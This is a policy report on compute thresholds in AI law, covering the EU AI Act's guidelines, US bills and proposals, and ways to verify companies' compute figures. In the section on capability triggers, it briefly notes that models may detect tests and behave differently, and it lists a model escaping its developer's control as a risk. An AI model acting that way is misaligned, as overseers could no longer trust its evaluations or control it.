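Under California's fine-tuning rule, a developer must add the compute of the original training run to that of any changes it "applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's 10²⁶ FLOP model becomes a frontier developer, however little compute it adds. The European Commission addressed this case explicitly in guidelines it published in July 2025. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

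### The 10²³ criterion

A company first has to decide whether its model is "general-purpose". The European Commission presumes that it is if the model took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

The criterion is only indicative. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech meets both conditions, but the Commission does not treat it as general-purpose because its range of tasks is too narrow. The same goes for models that only upscale images or play chess. In exceptional cases, a model below 10²³ FLOP can also be general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks well.

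Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source providers are exempt from most of the documentation unless their model poses systemic risk.

### What counts toward 10²⁵

The Commission uses "training compute" in two senses. For the 10²³ criterion, a company counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model crosses 10²⁵, it counts all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities.

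| Counts toward 10²⁵ | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the company merges or builds on | Training a teacher model for distillation |
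| | Training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |
| | Recomputation to save memory |

The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because a company may not be able to tell it from other public data. It also leaves out research that helps only through what people learn from it, which excludes most of the compute that companies use for development.

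A company that starts from the parameters of a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP must count all of that compute towards its legal total, but a company that trains a new model on the same model's answers, a method called distillation, counts none of it. Distillation can pass on much of the original model's ability, so two models with similar skills and the same ancestor may have very different legal totals.

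A company can use any estimation method. The Commission describes two, both covered earlier in this report. The hardware-based approach estimates compute from chips, time and utilisation, while the architecture-based approach uses 6ND for large dense transformers. A company with a mixed cluster averages the peak rates of its chips, weighted by the number of each. With 3,000 H100s and 1,000 B300s, the average 16-bit peak is about 1,304 trillion operations per second. If the number of chips changes during the run, the company calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

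Because the permitted error is 30% of the reported figure, a model whose true total is between 0.7 and 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be estimated on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold. A model that took 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP could have an honest estimate of 9.9 × 10²⁴ and not require notification, while one that took 7.5 × 10²⁴ could have an estimate of 1.05 × 10²⁵ and require it. The margin doesn't entitle a company to pick the lowest figure in the range, and the Commission expects companies to document their assumptions and uncertainties.

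### Notification and rebuttal

A company has two weeks to give notice once its estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. If its first estimate is below this threshold, it must keep monitoring its compute for as long as it develops the model.

Providers may need to monitor compute long after release, because the Commission treats everything they do after the large pretraining run as work on the same model. If a company releases a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning a year later, the total passes the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold and the company has to notify the Commission.

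With the notification, the company may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk, mainly by showing that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The company must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results or forecasts from scaling laws, and the Commission strongly advises it to include details of the architecture, data and training methods. The Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

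A company cannot avoid classification by promising safety measures such as filters or restricted access, because the Commission regards these as ways to manage a risk that still exists.

The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission plans to reject it, the company sees a draft decision and can respond. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the company learns of the decision, but the company must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, regardless of the model's compute. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give new reasons.

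The Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### The one-third rule

Many companies adapt a model that another company trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. The company's duties then cover only the modification, so it documents its own changes and data but not the original training. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission.

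A relative threshold makes sense because fine-tuning on the same data takes more compute for a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover minor changes to large models and miss major changes to small ones.

If the original total is unknown and can't be estimated, the company uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which can be much stricter. The costs below assume H100s at 40% utilisation and $2.74 per hour.

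| Original model | The modifier becomes a provider above | Approximate compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP, total known | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $64 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP, total unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $6.4 million |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (DeepSeek-V3), total known | 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $2.1 million |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, total unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | $64,000 |

Developers of large closed models rarely publish their compute totals, so a modifier may fall under the second row instead of the first.

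The rule also leaves a gap just below 10²⁵ FLOP. If a different company adds the 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the earlier model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, it adds only 17% of the original compute, so it doesn't become a provider. The original provider also remains below the threshold. The model has now used 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but apparently nobody has to submit a notification for it, although the original provider would have had to if it had done the same work.

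The Commission says that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Reinforcement learning could increase the number, since it lets a company use a lot of compute on a finished model without a huge new dataset.

### Where two careful companies can disagree

Imagine two companies that each use the same methods to train a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens. Attention adds 8% to the arithmetic, and crashes force them to repeat 5% of the training. Each company also generates two trillion tokens of synthetic data with a 400-billion-parameter model and uses a reward model to score attempts.

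| Item | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | 8.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Attention | Left out | 0.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Steps repeated after crashes | Left out | 0.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Generating synthetic data | Published, so left out | Private: 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Running the reward model | Left out | 0.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Only the second company notifies the Commission, though both can defend their figures. The first can leave out attention because the Commission's own formula does. The repeated steps updated the parameters, but the company then discarded those updates, and the guidelines don't cover this case. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model but don't mention the compute used to run it. The general rule, to count whatever contributed to the model's capabilities, supports the second company on that point.

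The largest item, the synthetic data, isn't a matter of judgement. The first company could leave it out because it had published the data, and publishing data has no effect on what the model can do.

Distillation can produce a far larger disagreement. In one common form, the teacher reads the same text as the student, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Training a student with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the teacher has 400 billion active parameters, its forward passes over the text take another 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher, but these passes are part of training the student, so its general rule seems to include them. A company that took the exclusion to cover these passes as well would report less than a fifth of the total.

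### How many models the lines catch

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast the number of models above each line in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). By the end of 2028, they expect:

| Line | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

They also expect each year to bring more new models above the lines than the year before.

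By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers announced about two a month during 2024. At that rate, the total would reach about 115 by the end of 2028, which is within the forecast's interval but well below its median, so reaching the median would require a faster pace. Epoch had to estimate the compute of many of these models, so some may be misclassified.

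The forecast for the 10²⁶ threshold looks more doubtful after McCandlish's disclosure. If a leading developer can release most of its models below that threshold, the number of models above it could be low even while models become much more capable. A low count would then be weak evidence of how much risk there was to regulate.

Regulators also count models differently from researchers, who tend to count each release. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pretraining run as a single model. GPT-4o and o1 would therefore be one model if they share a pretrained base, as their nearly identical losses suggest.

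### Lines that move with the frontier

If a fixed threshold covers more models every year, lawmakers could instead define it relative to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning tested a rule that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Their median forecast was that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator with a fixed staff could plan for that number, and smaller developers would drop out of scope as the largest runs grew.

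However, a model doesn't become safer because a competitor has trained a larger one. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP can help someone build a biological weapon, it can still do so after another company finishes a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Under the factor-of-ten rule, that run would raise the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, and the smaller model would no longer be covered. Algorithmic progress makes this worse, because it reduces the compute needed for a given dangerous ability while the threshold rises.

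Companies would also find a moving threshold hard to comply with. They would need to know the size of the largest run, which its developer may keep secret, and a competitor's announcement could change their duties halfway through training.

The EU's 10²⁵ threshold is fixed until the Commission changes it through a delegated act, a procedure for updating parts of the law. But the test for rebutting the presumption compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time, and the Commission expects that standard to rise. A model slightly above 10²⁵ should therefore have a better chance of an exemption each year. Its developer still has to notify the Commission and argue for the exemption, so the number of notifications could keep growing even if the number of regulated models doesn't.

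### Tests based on revenue and spending

A law's requirements can also depend on the company behind the model. California applies its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the FRONTIER Act would take this approach further.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced that bill in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). An opinion newsletter, amuseonx, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, sets out what it would require of the larger ones:

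- Large developers publish a framework for catastrophic risks and have an independent auditor check each year that they follow it.
- Very large developers also hire a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether the framework is good enough. This tier requires revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including affiliated companies.

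In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defends the tiers by arguing that not every AI developer needs the same regulation. A company with billions in revenue can afford the large fixed costs of an audit more easily than a start-up can. Revenue is also easier to verify than an operation count because it appears in audited accounts.

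A test based on research spending can also catch a company that keeps each training run just below a compute threshold, because the company still has to pay for its experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

The case against these tests is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A well-funded laboratory with no product could spend $12 billion in three years and still fall outside the FRONTIER Act's top tier, because that tier requires both high revenue and high spending. A model can also be dangerous before it earns any revenue. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this point about another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, in *AI #179 Part 2*. That bill tests a model's past revenue, so every new model would start out uncovered, although he writes that "Day one is the most dangerous day." He suggests using expected revenue or the whole company's revenue instead. California's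 test already uses the whole company's revenue, but from the previous calendar year, so the duties could still apply a year late to a company growing very fast.

These tests can also miss capable foreign developers. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to mid-2025. It would have needed nearly $800 million in other AI research costs to reach a $1 billion threshold.

The FRONTIER Act's final form is uncertain. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the Act, adding new audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. According to the same report, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

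### Capability triggers

The most direct approach is to regulate models based on what they can do. A capability trigger would cover a dangerous model trained with little compute and exempt a harmless large one. It also wouldn't need updating each time someone found a more efficient training method.

A capability threshold is difficult to apply in practice because somebody has to test the model to find out whether the law applies. A small developer might have to run tests for biological and cyber risks, which could cost more than complying with some of the duties, whereas it can show that it falls below a compute threshold with one multiplication. The Commission considered it infeasible to list precisely what a model must be able to do to count as general-purpose, and chose compute partly because so many companies need a simple check. It has left open the use of benchmarks later.

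By the time test results arrive, the company already has the model and someone could steal it. Tests can also miss abilities, either because the testers didn't find the right prompts or because the model detected the test and behaved differently.

Most current proposals therefore use a simple test to decide who is covered, then use capability to decide what happens to a model. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, works this way, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The government could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

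In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei called for safety and security standards that depend on a model's capability level, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Under his proposal, officials could stop a company from training or deploying a model that reached a given level without meeting the matching standard. To enforce this during training, they would need to test unfinished models or forecast their capabilities, and individual abilities are hard to forecast.

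### Anthropic's proposal and David Sacks's objection

The dispute over where to draw the line in US law began before that essay. In *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed in June to cover developers that meet two conditions:

1. They develop models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.
2. They earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

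Covered developers would publish a safety framework and a risk report at least every six months, let an independent evaluator examine their models, and regularly test their security. A government agency would review the criteria every year. Anthropic suggested that a capability threshold might make sense later, as the compute needed to train dangerous models falls.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised the draft bill in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of his post on X, in which he asked whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier. He wrote that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as drafted it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

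Other critics thought the bill was too weak. Safety advocates said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He argued that the proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would impose costs on smaller developers that richer companies could absorb more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article puts the leading models at about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold.

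Sacks has a point about thresholds based on compute alone. At 40% utilisation and $2.74 per H100-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $19 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. A law with no other condition would cover many such companies, and more each year as computing gets cheaper.

The second condition changes the result for them. A start-up that spends $19 million on a training run would need to spend more than 50 times as much on research in a year, or earn $500 million from AI, before Anthropic's framework applied to it. The EconoTimes article doesn't mention this condition. Here is how four invented companies would fare under the June framework and the FRONTIER Act as introduced:

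| Company | Largest training run | AI revenue per year | AI research spending per year | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 2 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | $200 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mid-sized software company | 2 × 10²⁵ | $600 million | $400 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Laboratory with no product | 3 × 10²⁶ | None | $4 billion | Covered | Covered, but not in the top tier |
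| Leading developer with efficient methods | 8 × 10²⁵ | $20 billion | $15 billion | Covered | Not covered |

Because of the condition in the first row, the small-firm part of Sacks's objection does not apply to the June framework. It would still apply to the draft bill if Anthropic left out the revenue and spending figures. Baker Botts writes that the bill turns the framework's ideas into legislation, but attributes those figures only to the framework.

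The second row shows where he still has a case. Anthropic proposes a single tier, so a company with $600 million in AI revenue would have the same duties as one with $20 billion. Independent evaluations and six-monthly risk reports would cost the smaller company a much larger share of its income. The FRONTIER Act's tiers handle this better.

Sacks's "eventually" could also prove right if the framework covers companies that adapt other developers' models. Anthropic doesn't say whether fine-tuning a model that already took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as "developing" one. If it does, a successful software company could meet the first condition by fine-tuning a free model such as Llama 3.1 405B, and only the revenue and spending test could exempt it. A rule like the Commission's one-third criterion would settle whether fine-tuning counts.

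Sacks's alternative, raising the threshold to match the largest training runs, would protect smaller firms, but it could also exempt a leading developer whose methods are efficient (the fourth row). McCandlish's account suggests that Anthropic itself is close to being such a developer. His figures are unaudited and support his employer's position, although a higher threshold would have exempted many of Anthropic's own models.

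Sacks also makes the familiar charge that large companies propose rules to burden their rivals. Amodei had answered a similar charge in August, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies". The size condition is consistent with his claim where start-ups are concerned. A mid-sized rival would have more reason to doubt the claim, and Anthropic could address most of that concern by adding a lighter tier for companies just above the $500 million line.

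## Checking a reported compute figure

Compute laws depend on figures that companies calculate themselves. Ansari surveyed the rules in April 2026 and found that the EU, the US and the UK had no independent technical means of checking whether a reported figure was accurate, or whether a company had disclosed all the relevant training runs.

Public compute figures are almost always either outsiders' estimates, such as Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, or developers' own reports, such as Meta's 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B. A checked figure is one that somebody independent has compared with evidence such as logs or bills. Readers can partly check Meta's figure because Meta released the model and anyone can count its parameters, but they have to rely on Meta for the number of training tokens, which affects the total just as much. Companies can also manipulate a compute total, as they can any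 figure that triggers legal duties.

### Outside estimates

If a developer publishes a total, Epoch AI enters it in its database. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the model's size and data, because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilisation. When a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch can work backwards from benchmark scores:

1. It collects models with known training compute and their scores on many benchmarks.
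2. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. It reads off the amount of compute that matches the undisclosed model's score.
4. It checks the result by leaving out some of the scores, and combines it with anything known about the developer's hardware.

The third step assumes that the model is about as efficient as the models used to fit the curve. For the leading language models of 2024, Epoch fitted the curves only to models roughly as efficient as the Llama 3 family or more efficient. The estimate will still be too high if the developer's methods are unusually good. The method would probably produce a higher estimate for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although Epoch thinks GPT-5 used less compute.

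Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could use benchmark scores to spot-check models whose reported compute is well below a threshold. A high score could mean that the company reported falsely or that it used efficient methods, so it would be a reason to ask for records but would not by itself prove that the report was false.

Epoch's middle confidence label, "Likely", means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of ten of the estimate. One example is MedBERT, a medical language model. Its developers reported training it for a week on one V100 but didn't give the number format, which could change the result fourfold. Guessing utilisation alone usually leaves an estimate in the better "Confident" category, with its factor of three. (These definitions date from June 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, so they may not fit older copies of the data.)

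Epoch's confidence label describes whichever of compute, parameters and dataset size is least certain, so a model with well-documented compute can have a poor label because nobody knows its dataset size. Epoch also gives "Confident" to figures that developers report directly, on the grounds that there is little room for error. That is reasonable for arithmetic errors, but the label doesn't mean that anyone has checked the developer's claim.

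Epoch AI's database also has gaps, because it includes only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. The first model in it with an estimate above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, but a developer could have trained a model that large earlier and kept it private.

### Estimates close to a threshold

Suppose an analyst's best estimate for a model is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The chance that the true value is above the threshold depends on the likely error. Errors in compute estimates tend to multiply, so a log-normal distribution is a natural choice. Under this distribution, the true value is as likely to be twice the estimate as half of it. If one standard deviation is a factor of k, then

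chance of exceeding the threshold = 1 − Φ(ln(threshold ÷ estimate) ÷ ln k)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. Here ln(10 ÷ 9) is 0.105. If k is 1.3, the threshold is 0.40 standard deviations above the estimate and the chance of exceeding it is about 34%. If k is 2, it is only 0.15 standard deviations above and the chance is about 44%.

Epoch's labels can be converted to the same scale because a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. "Confident" corresponds to a k of 1.95, "Likely" to 4.1 and "Speculative" to 8.1. The table gives the chance that the true value exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

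| Best estimate | k = 1.3 | Confident | Likely | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁴ | under 0.1% | 4% | 19% | 28% |
| 9 × 10²⁴ | 34% | 44% | 47% | 48% |
| 3 × 10²⁵ | over 99.9% | 95% | 78% | 70% |

In the middle row, better information hardly helps. To bring the chance down to 5%, the analyst would need a 90% interval of about 11% either way, and the European Commission allows even companies themselves an error of 30%. A "Confident" estimate is good enough for a model a factor of three from the threshold, but no outside estimate is likely to show whether a model at 9 × 10²⁴ is above or below it.

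It also matters whether "best estimate" means the median or the mean. With a k of 2, the median is 9 × 10²⁴ but the mean is 1.14 × 10²⁵, because the true figure could be further above the median than below it. Two analysts with identical beliefs could therefore report figures on different sides of the threshold if one gave the median and the other the mean.

A count of models above a threshold is more reliable than a claim that any one model is above it. If ten models have "Confident" estimates of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and ten more have "Confident" estimates of 1.1 × 10²⁵, about four of the first group would really be above the 10²⁵ threshold and about four of the second would be below it, so the count would still be about right. The errors would not cancel if the analyst made the same mistake for every model, such as assuming too high a utilisation.

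### Records an auditor could examine

Take again the run of 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which lasts about 67 days on 10,000 H100s. An auditor who wanted to check that figure afterwards could ask for the following records:

| Record | What it would show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training configuration | 240 billion parameters, the batch size and the planned number of steps | Whether the run followed the plan |
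| Job logs | Steps completed, speed and restarts | Work on other clusters |
| Bills | About 16 million H100-hours | What the chips did in those hours |
| Saved checkpoints | The model's size and how its parameters changed | How much computation caused the changes, unless someone repeats part of it |
| Chip telemetry | Operations performed, data traffic and power | Which model the operations were for |
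| Power records | About 22 GWh, at nearly 14 MW | What kind of computing used the power |

A cloud provider's bill is more independent evidence than the developer's own configuration files and logs, because it comes from another company that expects payment. It is less independent if the two companies have close ties, and a developer that owns its chips won't have one. A bill also gives only an upper limit on training compute. In the time billed, the chips in the example could have performed 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at their full 16-bit rate, 2.5 times the true figure.

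Providers also know how a customer's chips were connected. A customer that rented ten thousand chips with fast links for two months was probably doing a large training run. The Commission may have trouble getting this information, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers voluntarily ask their providers for the data and submit it as proof.

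Chip telemetry comes closest to a direct count. The H100 has built-in counters for operations, memory accesses and data traffic, but Ansari notes that they were designed for debugging and that firmware can access them, so they offer weak protection against a hostile operator. The counters would also count recomputation, which companies do not have to report and which could raise the total by up to a third.

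An auditor can estimate chip-hours from energy use. Epoch's formula for training power multiplies 700 watts for an H100 by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by 1.08 for cooling and other overheads, which gives about 1.38 kilowatts. But 700 watts is the chip's rated maximum. If the power draw per chip was a fifth lower, 22 GWh would mean 25% more chip-hours. The auditor would still need to know the utilisation to calculate the compute. An auditor also can't tell AI training from a climate simulation using power records, and Ansari found no published study of how often these records would lead to a false alarm.

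The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy use, so the Commission can ask for several of these figures and compare them. Erben and colleagues would treat two estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. They chose such a large threshold because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A company could therefore report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and have a chip-based estimate of 1.8 × 10²⁵ without arousing suspicion.

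The comparison is much more precise with measured inputs. The two methods differed by 16% for Llama 3.1 405B, even with an assumed utilisation, and by 8% for Beam once lost time was included. An auditor with access to logs could reasonably ask for an explanation of any gap above about 20%. However, close agreement is weaker evidence if the company supplied all the inputs.

### Runs outside the log

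An accurate log of one run doesn't rule out other runs that contributed to the model. For example, compute used to generate private training data counts under the Commission's rules. The company would probably have generated that data on other chips, perhaps months earlier, so the log of the main run wouldn't include it.

To rule out missing work, an auditor would have to account for everything the company's chips did over the period, which is far harder than checking one run. Epoch estimates that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. Even if an auditor explained 95% of the rest, the unexplained part would be nearly half as large as all the final runs combined.

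Outsiders can't check reported compute figures for some companies. Epoch AI's estimate of Google DeepMind's capacity ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents because Epoch doesn't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and other products.

Employees may be the best source on this point, since they know which earlier models and datasets went into a release. Erben and colleagues recommend protecting whistleblowers at both developers and cloud providers, and note that the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive. They also discuss requiring cloud providers to identify their largest customers, as banks must do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could then see which customers could have trained a large model and ask whether those customers had declared one.

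### Accounting standards

An auditor also needs a standard for what the total should include. Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributed to a deployed model's parameters unless a clear criterion excludes it. This suits an audit because the company has to justify each item it leaves out.

They would generally leave out the work of generating synthetic data, partly because it is hard to measure. A developer may keep one generated answer in ten or one in a hundred, so the compute behind each retained answer can vary tenfold. The public dataset UltraFeedback used 17 different models, many of them from companies that don't disclose compute. The Commission's rule counts more of the work because it includes private synthetic data, but an auditor can only apply it if the company kept records of what it generated and discarded.

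Erben and colleagues also list what a company should submit with its notification:

- the number and type of chips for each training phase
- the expected utilisation and number format
- the estimation method and its assumptions
- the shortest and longest planned duration
- the training timeline

Parts of Meta's Llama 3 paper have been described as a good model for reporting compute, though the paper lacks full information about the training data and specific dates. With these details, an official could recalculate the compute estimate instead of just reading it.

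Two other documents address the lack of a common standard. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published an issue brief on measuring training compute in 2024. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for writing a standard that leaves little room for gaming, works consistently across companies and jurisdictions, and avoids discouraging safety work. A rule that counted safety testing towards a threshold would give developers a reason to do less of it.

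### Repeating part of the training

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check a training run without repeating all of it. The developer gives the verifier a "training transcript", which contains the data, the code, the settings and the checkpoints saved along the way. The check has four parts:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any of the data changes. The hash determines the model's random starting values and the order of the data. The verifier can recompute it later, and a transcript with different data would require a different order.
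2. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint has memorised the text that the developer says it has just processed. The measure is the model's average loss on text held back from training, minus its loss on the training text. This normally jumps right after the model processes a text and then fades.
3. The verifier looks for unusually large changes in the parameters between checkpoints.
4. For segments that look suspicious, the verifier repeats the training from one checkpoint to the next and compares the results. They won't match exactly, because small hardware effects make every run slightly different.

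If the verifier samples 1% of the data, the new tests (the first two parts) use about 1.3% of the original training compute. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP that cost $192 million in rent, the tests would cost about $2.5 million.

Retraining is more expensive. In the main experiment, Choi and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and saved its state 18 times, so each segment took about 5.6% of total compute. If half the segments in such a run contained undeclared data, retraining three at random would give a 90% chance of including at least one of them. This would use 17% of the original compute, which would cost $32 million for the larger run. Saving checkpoints more often would reduce the compute needed to repeat each segment but use more storage.

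Choi and colleagues also ran experiments in which they secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% more in the form of computer code. The memorisation test did not detect the additions, because a verifier can't test for text it doesn't know about. But the parameters had moved further than usual, and retraining gave a visibly different result. Choi and colleagues accept that the method could miss modest additions to a few segments.

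This weakness matters more for checking data than for checking compute. Even a small amount of dangerous or copyrighted text could matter, but adding 5% to one of 18 segments raises the compute total by only 0.3%, and adding 50% raises it by 2.8%. Both increases are well within the Commission's 30% margin.

The method's bigger limitation for checking compute is that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates the data during training and the developer can't fix it in advance. Outsiders also find compute hardest to estimate for reinforcement learning, so an audit would add most there.

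The method is also unproven on models with more than a billion parameters, the largest size tested, although memorisation became clearer as models grew. The verifier needs access to the developer's data and parameters, and hardware that can repeat parts of the run. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as a starting point and don't claim they are secure against every false transcript.

### Inspecting chips for undeclared runs

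A training transcript can only help with a run that the developer has declared. To detect undeclared runs, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes inspecting the chips. At random times, each chip's firmware would briefly pause the chip, save a copy of the part of the model in the chip's memory, and store a hash of that copy where the owner can't alter it. Inspectors would later read the hashes from a random sample of chips. For each hash, the owner would have to produce a training transcript that leads to the saved copy. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that inspectors knew which chips existed.

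The number of chips inspectors need to check depends mainly on what share of the owner's chips took part in the run. Suppose 1% of a company's chips took part, and each of them had a 95% chance of saving a copy in the past month. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.95% chance of holding evidence, and inspectors need to check about 240 chips to have a 90% chance of finding some. If 10% of the chips took part, they need to check about 24.

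Shavit calculated how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of detecting a training run within 30 days of its end. He assumed that the chips were H100s and that each saved a copy of the model's weights every ten days on average.

| Size of run | Owner with 100,000 chips | Owner with 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
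| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures apply to runs at least twice the size shown. A copy of the model saved early in a run can't show that the run exceeded the legal threshold, because the developer might have stopped before reaching it. Inspectors can compensate by designing their checks for half the threshold, but the scheme is still better at finding large undeclared runs than at deciding whether a declared run is just over the threshold.

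The last column treats all the world's chips as one fleet. For chips three times as fast as the H100, Shavit estimated that detecting runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, twice the number Shavit assumed, which would raise his estimate to about 470 inspectors.

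Shavit identifies three sources of overhead: pauses to save copies, storage for the transcripts, and compute to check them. If 10,000 chips each save a copy every ten days, one of them pauses about every 86 seconds. Chips in a large run usually wait for one another, so a one-second pause each time would take up 1.2% of the whole job's time. Each full checkpoint may take up terabytes, and the owner would have to keep transcripts until an inspection. Shavit thinks developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more readily than one of 20%.

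Nobody yet has a method of checking transcripts that is both efficient and provably secure. Firmware can't yet reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, so owners would have to exempt some chips. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

### What is ready in 2026

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms for readiness. Some get different ratings for their simpler and more advanced versions. These are examples:

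| Rating | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud billing records, coarse power monitoring, physical inspections |
| Near term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, software that verifies a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Tamper-resistant operation counters, proof of training, secure reports from chips about their workload |
| Speculative | Cryptographic approval of a training run by several parties |

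Recognising AI training from a cluster's power and network use also counts as deployable where the operator cooperates. Classifiers have identified training with 95% accuracy, but no one has systematically tested them against an operator who tries to mislead them.

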